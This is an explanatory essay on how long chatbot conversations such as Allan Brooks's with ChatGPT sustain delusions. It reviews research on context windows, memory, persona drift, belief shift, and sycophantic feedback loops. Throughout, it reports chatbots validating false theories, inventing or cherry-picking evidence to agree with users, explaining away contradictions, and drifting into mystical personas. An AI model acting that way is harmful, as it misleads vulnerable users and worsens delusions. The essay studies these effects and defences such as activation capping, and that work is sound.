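Allan Brooks and ChatGPT wrote about 1.09 million words, or about 1.45 million tokens at the common estimate of 75 English words to 100 tokens. Software developers using GPT-4o, ChatGPT's standard model at the time, had a context window of 128,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o*, but most ChatGPT users got much less. A price list that OpenAI published in April 2024 shows windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, depending on the plan. *We need bigger context windows in ChatGPT* (2025), a subscriber's complaint on the company's forum, puts the free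 plan at 8,000 and the Plus plan at 32,000. Brooks started on the free plan and moved to the $20-a-month subscription within a week, as DT Next reports.

| Window | Tokens | Words (rough) | Share of Brooks's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free plan | 8,000 | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| Plus plan | 32,000 | 24,000 | 2.2% |
| Developers' maximum | 128,000 | 96,000 | 8.8% |

On the Plus plan, the model's context window could hold about 66 of some 3,000 pages. On average, ChatGPT had written 22,000 of the 24,000 words in the window, and Brooks had written the other 2,000. Together they produced more than 50,000 words a day, so a morning's text would have left the window by the evening.

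Even these shares are probably too high, because code and formulas usually take more tokens per word than prose, and the window also has to hold the system prompt, any memories and the reply. In 2026, the free plan had a total window of 27,000 tokens but room for only about 12 pages of input, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*.

Context windows have grown since Brooks's conversation. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* reports that ChatGPT Plus subscribers get 54,000 tokens with the faster models and 256,000 with reasoning models. Developers can give GPT-6 Astra up to 1,050,000 tokens, enough for only 72% of Brooks's transcript.

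A chatbot needs very little text to pick up the frame, however. In the New York Times test, Gemini and Claude Opus 4 were each given fewer than 20 messages of Brooks's conversation. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day, both models confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. A model can apparently infer from so few messages that there has been a great discovery and that its role is to help, but it can't recover a number that last came up two weeks earlier.

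### What carries the details

ChatGPT's memory feature carries some details from one chat to the next. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes the version OpenAI introduced that April. ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of his past conversations and inserted it into the context window at the start of each new chat. He got ChatGPT to print the summary, which recorded his home town, his technical interests, his habit of checking calculations and his fondness for pelicans. He had first noticed the feature when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and ChatGPT added a large sign he hadn't asked for, with the name of his town on it.

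A summary of a co-written theory could easily use the theory's terms without mentioning the doubts about it. "The user is developing a theory of time based on the Chronal Constant" would be short and accurate, but it would leave out the objection that nobody has ever measured such a constant. Summaries don't have to lose this kind of context. Willison had worried that one silly conversation might have too much influence on later ones, but his summary included the fact that he sometimes asked for theatrical characters, and he thought it showed fairly good taste in general.

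Brooks had this kind of memory for at most part of his spiral. Free users did not get a version of it until June 2025, so before he upgraded, ChatGPT had only short saved notes to work from. After the upgrade, unless he had turned the feature off, each new chat would have started with a summary of the old ones. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed his transcript for the New York Times, said a new chat under this system is "actually not fresh".

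OpenAI evaluates its current memory system by whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and keeps its information up to date. These standards are sensible for helping a user shop for camera equipment, but they don't measure whether a remembered theory is correct. A system that met all three could carry the Chronal Constant forward as reliably as the user's camera model. Deleting the chat where the theory began may not remove it from memory. When OpenAI introduced saved memories, it told users that they had to delete the memory separately.

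ChatGPT's memory doesn't keep every detail, and OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* advises people to save anything they always want it to keep. Users can also carry text over by pasting in a chapter, a list of laws or a saved persona file, such as the spores on Reddit. Pasting preserves the exact wording but takes up space in the context window. Fifty pages of Brooks's transcript would have filled about three-quarters of his window.

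A user can retell earlier material in very few words. If Brooks had opened an empty chat and asked how chronoarithmics could help people talk to dolphins, a model could have inferred from that question alone that chronoarithmics is a theory, that it relates to time and numbers, and that he wanted another application for it. Only the user can also compare page 20 with page 2,000, provided they have read and remember both.

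Some continuity may come from the genre. The Stanford researcher Jared Moore, who also saw parts of the transcript, speculated to the New York Times that chatbots may have learned to follow the plots of thrillers, science fiction and film scripts. In a thriller, the hero who discovers a threat to the world's banks warns the authorities, gets no answer and begins to suspect that someone is watching. A model trained on many such stories can continue the plot from the last few pages.

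### Why names last longer than facts

Within the window, models connect new text to old through a mechanism called attention. When the model is about to produce a token, it computes a list of numbers, q, that works like a search query. Each earlier token i has a list of its own, kᵢ, that works like an index entry. The weight the model gives to token i is

wᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ/√d)

where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the tokens the model can see. The better the query matches an entry, the more that token contributes to the prediction. If the model has just written "Chronal", the places where that word occurred before can get a high weight, and "Constant" came next in all of them. Large models run many such searches side by side, and some pick up grammar, tone or layout. This is a large part of how in-context learning keeps a style going.

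A name that occurs on every page can stay in use after the page that introduced it drops out of the window, because the remaining pages still contain it and the model writes it again on the next page. A fact that appears only once leaves the window with its page. If the chatbot remarked in the first week that the Return travels more slowly than the Outbound, and neither the chatbot nor the user repeated it, a reply in the third week could easily make the Return the faster of the two.

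Attention weights always add up to 1, so attention to a new page leaves less for the earlier ones. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models were given a character to play in the system prompt. The models drifted out of character within a few turns because their attention to the prompt declined. In a long co-written text, a rule that nobody repeats or applies will probably lose its effect in the same way.

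In tests on stories, models have been weak at this kind of consistency. In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov inserted plot holes into human-written stories and asked language models to find them. The models struggled, and did worse as the stories got longer. The researchers also found that plot holes were more than 50% more common in models' summaries of stories than in the human originals, and more than twice as common in stories the models generated. Several products use summaries to carry a long text forward, so a contradiction that enters the summary becomes part of what the next chat builds on. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and today's are probably better.

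### How vague terms hide contradictions

A long text can seem more consistent than this because much of it is too vague to contradict itself. If the Chronal Constant is 4.2 seconds on page 20 and 7 seconds on page 900, the text contradicts itself. But a reader can accept that it is "the rhythm of becoming" on page 20 and "the silence between moments" on page 900, and may even feel that the idea has deepened.

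In Brooks's theory, numbers are not static and can "emerge" over time. ChatGPT applied the theory to logistics, cryptography, astronomy and quantum physics, and later to levitation. None of these applications could conflict with the theory, because nobody had defined what it meant for a number to emerge. The name also varied, and the New York Times reports that ChatGPT called the framework "Chronoarithmics or similar names". The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the formulas and programs for the newspaper, said they blurred precise mathematical terms with informal readings of the same words. A reader can catch a mistake late in a mathematical text only if its terms keep the meanings they were given at the start.

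If a user does notice a contradiction, the chatbot may explain it away instead of correcting it. For example, if the user asks why the constant has changed, the chatbot could say that 4.2 seconds is its resting value and 7 seconds its excited value. The theory now has two new terms and looks more sophisticated, but both terms came from a mistake. Novelists also explain away inconsistencies in their worlds, and readers often enjoy the result. But a theory will stay coherent whether or not it is true if every contradiction is explained away like this.

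### What happens to a model's sense of what is true?

A chatbot that writes fluently about a false theory might still represent the theory as false internally. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Some properties of the text correspond to a direction in these lists, which means that a weighted sum of the numbers is enough to detect them. A linear probe is such a sum. To make a probe for factuality, the researchers gave Gemma simple yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, each with both possible answers. They took the activations h at the word "Yes" or "No" and fitted weights w and a constant b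 so that the score

φ = w·h + b

was high for true answers and low for false ones. To summarise a set of questions, they subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's for each question and added up the differences. A positive total, or margin, means that the model represents the true answers as the more factual ones. If the margin is negative, the false answers have taken their place.

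The researchers' first probe failed when they told the model that it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers, which turned the margin negative. The probe may have been detecting the answer that fit the context, which is usually the true one. They therefore fitted a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to pick out the true answer in both.

They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was a dialogue about a model's consciousness that Shanahan and Singler had published in 2024. In the other, a role-play about chakras, the chatbot ends up describing itself as a god. On general questions, the new probe's margin stayed roughly the same throughout. On questions about the topic of the conversation it turned negative. The answers Gemma favoured changed in a similar way:

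| Questions | Correct with an empty window | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Gemma got every chakra question wrong. "Yes" and "no" were correct equally often, so a model that was merely confused would have got about half the questions right. Gemma's answers all fitted the conversation instead. Its accuracy fell mainly on questions about that topic. Such a model could help write a long mystical text that never contradicts itself and still answer a physics question correctly in the middle of it.

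The consciousness figures are harder to interpret because the researchers had to treat one answer to a question like "Do you experience qualia?" as correct, and philosophers disagree about the answer. They chose the more dramatic chakras conversation partly because its questions are less ambiguous.

Who wrote the chatbot's replies made little difference. When the researchers gave Gemma the user's side of the consciousness dialogue and let it write its own replies, the margin turned negative in much the same way.

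The margin moved much less after declared fiction than after the conversations. It hardly moved after a request for a story followed by a science-fiction tale about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after a tale about a conscious language model with the tested model's own name. This fits the idea that labelling a text as fiction protects the model's representation of the facts. But the stories also differed from the conversations in form, because the model narrated them instead of speaking as a character over several turns. A fairer comparison would replay the chakras conversation with an opening line declaring it a scene from a novel.

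The shift also grew with model size, so a larger model is not necessarily a safer co-author. The shift was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of its context.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. Their best evidence comes from replaying an argument in which two copies of a model take opposite sides on whether they are conscious. The representations swung back and forth with each speaker, which would be unlikely if the model had a settled belief. In another test, they added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the user says it was an evaluation and the chatbot criticises its own replies. The margin recovered much of the way but did not become clearly positive again. ChatGPT's sudden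 confession to Brooks may have been a similar change of role, although nobody has examined the model's internal representations for that conversation.

### Does the text change a model's opinions?

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of change by asking models for a position, having them do something that filled the context window, and asking again. They use "belief" to mean the position a model states, whatever may be going on inside it.

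Some of the activities were attempts to change the model's position. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model used relevant information to persuade them, the figures were 72.7% and 27.2%.

The researchers also tested activities with no persuasive purpose. In one, models read political books and other publications, up to 80,000 words at a time, and then answered a set of survey questions again. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 18.4% and GPT-5 13.5%, mostly in the direction of the text. When models did their own research on the web, which gave them only short excerpts and summaries, they changed between 1.7% and 10.8% of their answers. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, so unstable answers alone can't explain its larger change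 after reading.

More text did not always lead to larger changes in a model. In the persuasion experiments, models' stated positions moved in the early rounds and then levelled off, but their behaviour, measured by the actions and tools they chose for a task, kept changing as the conversation went on. Longer reading generally led to larger shifts with conservative books, while with progressive books a shift usually came early or not at all.

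Geng and colleagues also tested which part of a book shifts a chatbot's answers. They blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to a survey question. With conservative books, Grok 4 still shifted on 83% to 90% of the questions, against 90% for the full text. This test used only a few books and questions, which may explain the high rates. The researchers conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its particular facts. That would help to explain how a frame survives in a co-written text after most of its arguments have left the context window. But the results don't fully support this conclusion, because Grok 4 also shifted on 77% to 90% of the questions when it read only the closely related sentences. Either those sentences or the rest of the book seems to have been nearly enough by itself, as one might expect of a political book that leans the same way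 throughout.

The study did not test creative writing or collaborative problem-solving, the activities closest to writing a cosmology with a chatbot. It also did not measure how long the shifts last.

### The Assistant axis

Geng and colleagues measured a model's statements about a topic, while Lu and colleagues measured how far a model had moved from the Assistant character, which is called persona drift when the move is gradual.

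They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including consultant, prophet and ghost. With five different instructions per role, that made 1,200 answers for each. They averaged the activations for every role that a model had successfully played, did the same for the model as its ordinary self, and defined the Assistant axis as

v = (average as the Assistant) − (average over all fully played roles)

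The researchers placed each reply on the axis by measuring how far its activations extend in the direction v. The axis runs from replies like those of the Assistant, a consultant or a reviewer to replies like those of a bard or a ghost. The researchers also looked for the main way the roles differed from one another, without singling out the Assistant, and found nearly the same direction.

The researchers could move a model along the axis by adding a multiple of v to its activations. Qwen claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo when pushed a little way from the Assistant end, and Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose when pushed to the extreme. The direction seems to exist before post-training. Two models that had only been pretrained described their purpose in spiritual or religious terms much less often when the researchers pushed them towards the Assistant end. If mysticism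 lies at the far end from the Assistant in many models, that would help explain why awakened chatbots from different companies sound alike, but not why they talk about spirals.

#### Which conversations cause drift

To see what makes a model drift from the Assistant in practice, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing. All three models drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, with each of the three simulated users.

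Practical questions, editing and well-defined tasks kept a model close to its Assistant persona. It drifted away when the user shared something painful, asked for a particular authorial voice, pressed it to reflect on its own nature, or demanded to know what its experience was like.

A model that had drifted could also move back. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the one before. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. In one test, they gave Qwen the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it returned to the Assistant's range and then refused half the time to help with a fake passport. Kevin Roose's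 request for help with buying a rake may have worked on Bing for the same reason.

A persona can still last for months, because the user's next message usually continues the same conversation. The chatbot's earlier messages also measurably influence its later ones.

Drift explains some of the documented cases better than others. It closely fits Micky Small's soulmate and the spiral personas, since the users in the spiral cases asked chatbots about the chatbots' inner lives. But Brooks spent much of his time on mathematics, code and letters to agencies, and requests of that kind tend to keep a model near the Assistant. So ChatGPT may have developed chronoarithmics largely as a helpful assistant with an ambitious client.

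#### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with a method they call activation capping. At certain layers, it replaces the activations h by

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula leaves positions on the Assistant's side of τ unchanged and moves any others up to τ. Suppose τ is 5. If a reply is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v, which brings the reply up to 5. The researchers set τ close to the Assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

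Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that try to draw a model into a harmful role, without lowering scores on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of the tests measured fiction writing, however. Asking for a particular authorial voice can move a model away from the Assistant, so capping might also make the villains in a novel duller.

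In one demonstration, a simulated user became convinced that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Without the cap, Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap in place, Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. This is promising, but the user's messages were fixed in advance. A real user who got a cautious reply might calm down, argue, or find another chatbot.

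### Has the model changed its mind?

All three studies found that text in the context window can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and that the effect depends on the kind of text. Two also found that the change can reverse quickly. Gemma's representations swung with each speaker in the argument, and Qwen returned to the Assistant's range after some practical questions. This favours the role-play reading over the idea that a model gradually comes to believe what it writes. Geng and colleagues speak of beliefs, but they define a belief by what the model says or does, so their results also fit the role-play reading.

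None of the studies shows how the text produces the change. Lampinen and colleagues say they have not established the mechanism, and Geng and colleagues call it unclear. Lu and colleagues come closest. They changed the model's behaviour by intervening on the axis, which shows that position on the axis affects what a model writes, but not how a user's message moves the model along it. The studies also leave open whether the reversal of factuality and the drift from the Assistant are the same event. Replaying the chakras conversation on a capped model could test this. If the factuality margin still turned negative, the reversal could occur without the model leaving the Assistant character, as may have happened in ChatGPT's conversation with Brooks.

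All of these conversations were also short. The debates lasted ten rounds and the simulated chats at most 15 turns, while Brooks and ChatGPT had more than 5,000 exchanges. No experiment included a text whose beginning had left the context window and been replaced by a summary, as normally happens when a text takes months to write.

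## Who drives the text, the user or the chatbot?

ChatGPT wrote about eleven words for every one of Allan Brooks's, but this doesn't show who drove his belief, because a chatbot can write nearly the whole text and still only echo what its user already half believes. One view is that the user was already becoming delusional and, without a chatbot, would have built the delusion around something else, such as the television. The rival view is that user and chatbot amplify each other, leaving the user more convinced than they would have been alone.

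Both sides can agree that the chatbot supplies much of the content, since television programmes have also supplied content for delusions. They disagree about whether the chatbot's messages strengthen the user's beliefs.

### Radio, television and chatbots

People with psychosis have long worked the technology of their time into their delusions, believing that the radio, the television or a website was sending them personal messages. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026) describes patients who felt that social media or their phones were reading their thoughts. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, see beliefs about chatbots as the latest example. The psychiatrist John Torous told the Harvard Gazette that no one would reasonably say that television causes psychosis.

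Heavy chatbot use could also be a result of the illness. A clinical review, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, considers it equally plausible that a psychiatric vulnerability comes first and leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. In one of Torous's examples, someone developing schizophrenia comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away probably wouldn't stop the schizophrenia.

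The survey *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gives the echo view a little support. Researchers coded 185 reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots and found delusions in 102 and a chatbot that validated the person's beliefs in 59. At least 43 of the reports with delusions therefore don't mention validation. But someone describing a crisis may leave out what the chatbot wrote, or may not have recognised it as validation.

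Carlbring and Andersson concede an obvious weakness in the comparison with television, which is that a chatbot answers the user. Torous can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but that wouldn't be true of a chatbot. A chatbot told Micky Small which bookshop to go to, which a television could not have done.

### The feedback loop

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that the exchange between user and chatbot amplifies the user's beliefs. In their account, a user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot, which tends to agree and adapts to the conversation, restates it in fluent, confident prose. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and voices the suspicion more strongly. The chatbot then continues from a text that includes this stronger message. Two of the researchers report a similar pattern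 among patients with emerging psychosis and mania in British clinics.

*New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026) describes a related proposal by psychiatrists in London and Germany. They call the loop an "amplification spiral" and attribute it to chatbots copying the user's way of speaking, personalising their replies and avoiding contradiction. A user may trust a theory more readily when the chatbot repeats it in the user's own vocabulary.

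*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion. In the classic form, a person with psychosis passes the delusion to someone close to them who is not psychotic. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, which makes the term more figurative than accurate. Dohnány and colleagues largely anticipate this objection, since by a chatbot's delusion they mean only that the chatbot can play the part of a deluded person.

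To test whether a user and a chatbot would make each other more paranoid, researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a user with some degree of paranoia and another copy play the chatbot. Each simulated user began by saying that their team hadn't invited them to lunch and that it felt intentional. The researchers ran 300 conversations of ten turns, and a third copy scored every message for paranoia. A more paranoid message from the user predicted a more paranoid reply (coefficient 0.450), and a more paranoid reply predicted a more paranoid next message from the user (0.374). Both coefficients are adjusted for how paranoid each side had already been.

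The first coefficient is some evidence about chatbots, although the researchers gave the chatbot one of six personas, some designed to reinforce paranoia. The second reflects how GPT-4o-mini writes a paranoid employee, and a real employee might have asked a colleague about the lunch. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking, so studying the disputed half of the loop required data from people.

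### Measuring influence in real conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* supplies such data, from the same 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues described. An LLM judge labeled each of 390,447 messages for whether it endorsed a delusion. Below, a "delusional message" is one the judge labeled as endorsing a delusion. The researchers asked how well earlier delusional messages predict later ones along four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user to their own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own. They call the last pathway self-consistency.

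They measured influence in log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 7% has about −2.6. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The scale is convenient because several influences on the same message can be added together.

For the chatbot's next message, the model is

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

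where α is the starting level, z₁ is what remains of the user's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is what remains of the chatbot's own. Each β is the strength of a pathway. Before each of the chatbot's turns, both remainders change according to

z_new = e^(−λ) × (z_old + u)

where u counts the delusional messages that have arrived on that pathway since the chatbot's last turn, and λ is the rate at which their influence fades. The half-life, ln(2)/λ, is the number of turns it takes for half of the influence to disappear. A second pair of equations does the same for the user's next message.

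#### The test of the echo view

If chatbots only echo their users, the chatbot's messages shouldn't help predict the user's next message once the user's own history is known. Mehta and colleagues tested this by fitting the model with and without the pathway from chatbot to user. The full model fitted much better. Twice the difference in log-likelihood, a measure of fit, was 2988.49. Leaving out the pathway removes three quantities (its average strength, its variation between people and its rate of fading), so the test has 3 degrees of freedom. A value above 16.3 would then occur by chance only once in a thousand times.

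This is strong evidence that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user will write next, but it is harder to establish whether they change it.

#### Strong influences and lasting ones

The table gives the estimated strength and half-life of each pathway, then how much of a single delusional message's effect remains at the next turn and at the third. Only the turns of the party being influenced count. The equation applies the fading before the first turn, so the effect at the third turn is the strength multiplied by e^(−3λ).

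| Pathway | Strength β | Half-life in turns | Left at the next turn | Left at the third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

The user's influence fades so quickly that less than a quarter of it reaches the next reply, so the 5.68 makes users look more powerful than they are. At an average starting level of −2.57, the chatbot has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion. One delusional message from the user raises that to about 21% in the next reply. By the third reply, if nothing else has happened, the chance is almost back to 7%. This quick fading fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's position on the Assistant axis depends mostly on the latest message.

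The chatbot's influence on the user is weaker at first. One delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%.

The chatbot's influence on itself starts lower than the user's influence on it, but is about nine times as large by the third turn. Because the chatbot's influence on itself fades slowly, the effect of one message adds to that of the next. According to the published estimates, if the user endorses a delusion in every message, the effect on the chatbot levels off at about 1.6, which by itself would give each reply a 28% chance of being delusional. If the chatbot endorses a delusion in every message, the effect on its own next message levels off at about 3.9, which would give a chance of about 80% even if the user had stopped contributing.

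The same pattern appears in the actual conversations. The chatbot's influence on itself averaged 1.09 over all the relevant messages, compared with 0.39 for the user's influence on themselves, 0.38 for the chatbot's influence on the user, and 0.24 for the user's influence on the chatbot. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its own earlier messages had multiplied the odds that the message would be delusional by more than seven. The user's messages had an effect that large for only 3.2% of the chatbot's messages.

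A chat model continues the text in its context, much of which it wrote itself. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push has ended. This complicates the usual explanation that sycophancy is to blame, because a chatbot that stopped flattering its user could still build on a constant it had invented the day before.

#### What the logs leave open

All 19 participants reported harm, so these numbers may not hold for other users. The statistical model also treats every label as correct, although the human majority agreed with only 75% of the judge's delusion labels on chatbot messages and 67% of those on user messages.

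Two features of the labelling could make the chatbot's pathways in particular look stronger than they are. First, the judge read each message together with the three before it. If a user gave a short, ambiguous reply to a page about cosmic destiny, the page may have made the reply look more delusional than it was, and the results would show this as the chatbot's influence on the user. Second, a message gets the delusional label only if it seems to express belief. A user who types "go on" keeps the theory going without getting the label, so the estimate of the chatbot's self-consistency may include some of the user's influence.

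Even perfect labels would not show whether one side's messages cause the other's. The researchers rely on Granger causality, which tests whether one series of events improves predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past allows. Something else can produce that pattern. If a user who hasn't slept for two nights steers the conversation back to a soulmate, both sides may write delusional messages for an hour without either having convinced the other of anything. An experiment would settle this, but deliberately drawing people into long delusional episodes would be unethical.

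Two of the four pathways, however, describe influence on the chatbot, and researchers can test those without human subjects. They could replace the chatbot's delusional messages in a log with neutral ones, keep the user's messages unchanged, and see how the chatbot continues. If the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier messages is as strong as it looks, the continuation should change a great deal. The model of influence also resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so it leaves out anything carried over by a memory feature or the user's own conviction.

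### How a perfect reasoner can be misled

A chatbot's agreement may persuade even careful people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who makes no reasoning errors. She follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In the paper's example, she is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in fact they are safe.

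In each round, the user states an opinion. The more strongly she leans towards an opinion, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the false belief with probability 2/5. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever evidence best supports the opinion she just stated, inventing it if necessary.

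Suppose she starts at 50%, remarks that she has doubts about the flu shot, and hears of a child with a severe allergic reaction. Evidence of this kind would turn up with probability 3/5 if vaccines were dangerous and 2/5 if they were safe, so Bayes' rule gives

P(dangerous) = (0.5 × 3/5) / (0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 0.6

The chatbot would have reported a similar result whatever the evidence was, so she learned nothing from the report and should have stayed at 50%. Her calculation would be correct if the chatbot had picked its report at random, as she assumes. At 60%, she is more likely to voice the same doubt again, and another such report takes her to 69%. Each such report multiplies her odds by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more reports for the false belief than against it, she is over 99% sure, the threshold Chandra and colleagues set for a catastrophic spiral.

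They ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, such spirals were very rare. Spirals were significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became sure of the falsehood. The other half became sure of the truth, but only because they had happened to voice it first.

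#### True statements and warnings

Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence helps but doesn't solve the problem, because a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can still choose which of the two pieces of evidence to report. When the user voices the false belief, the chance that at least one piece supports it is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, although only 40% of all the evidence does. A user who favours the false belief therefore hears true reports for it more often than against it. True opinions still have some advantage, since the chatbot can find support for them 84% of the time, and spirals are rarer than with a chatbot that invents evidence.

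The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. As she learns about vaccines, she also estimates how sycophantic it is, and she does much better. If the chatbot nearly always agrees with her, she notices and gives its reports little weight. A chatbot that is sycophantic up to half the time is harder to detect, and spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial one. A truthful sycophant did more damage to a warned user than one that invents evidence, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

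The "even" in the paper's title fits the warned user better than the first user, who reasons perfectly but from a false assumption about where her evidence comes from. The effect on the warned user has to be small, because someone who accurately understands how a chatbot selects its reports can become 99% sure of a falsehood in only about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she thinks possible. In this model, most of the danger comes from not realising that the chatbot chooses its evidence to please the user.

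A warning may help real people less than it helps her. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy and carried on anyway. They also cite studies in which some users who noticed the flattery found it acceptable or even welcome.

The simulated user can also consult only the chatbot, not friends, books or measuring instruments. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) points out that earlier mathematical models of spirals all leave out influences from outside the conversation. It also describes an extension by Gallacher in which a satisfied user makes the chatbot more sycophantic, which speeds up the spiral.

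### What agreement does to real users

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then gave them further examples. Participants guessed the rule three times, each time stating their confidence in the guess.

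The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two will feel encouraged by 8-10-12, but that example fits both the guess and the real rule, so it can't show which is right. 2-8-14 would show that the guess is wrong.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
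| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm every guess. Its users were slightly more confident at the end, and about 6% of them had found the rule. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise them enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Praise apparently hindered users less than a steady supply of examples that fit their guesses. Brooks's working code was the same kind of evidence as those examples.

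The figures for random examples may be somewhat inaccurate, because 16.1% of that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose examples always fitted. The puzzle also took most people only about five minutes, and nobody had a stake in the answer.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied politics, where people do have a stake. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Participants stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were, then talked to a chatbot (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their views more extreme and certain, and a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. One-sided facts accounted for the change in views, and validation for how much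 people enjoyed the conversation. Participants also considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased, which is roughly the mistake that Chandra and colleagues built into their first user.

A chatbot's agreement can also affect how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), about 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

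#### Agreement, neutrality and challenge

These effects depend on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. They didn't rate themselves more highly against the average person either. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants were no more inclined to blame the other person in a conflict after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after a neutral one.

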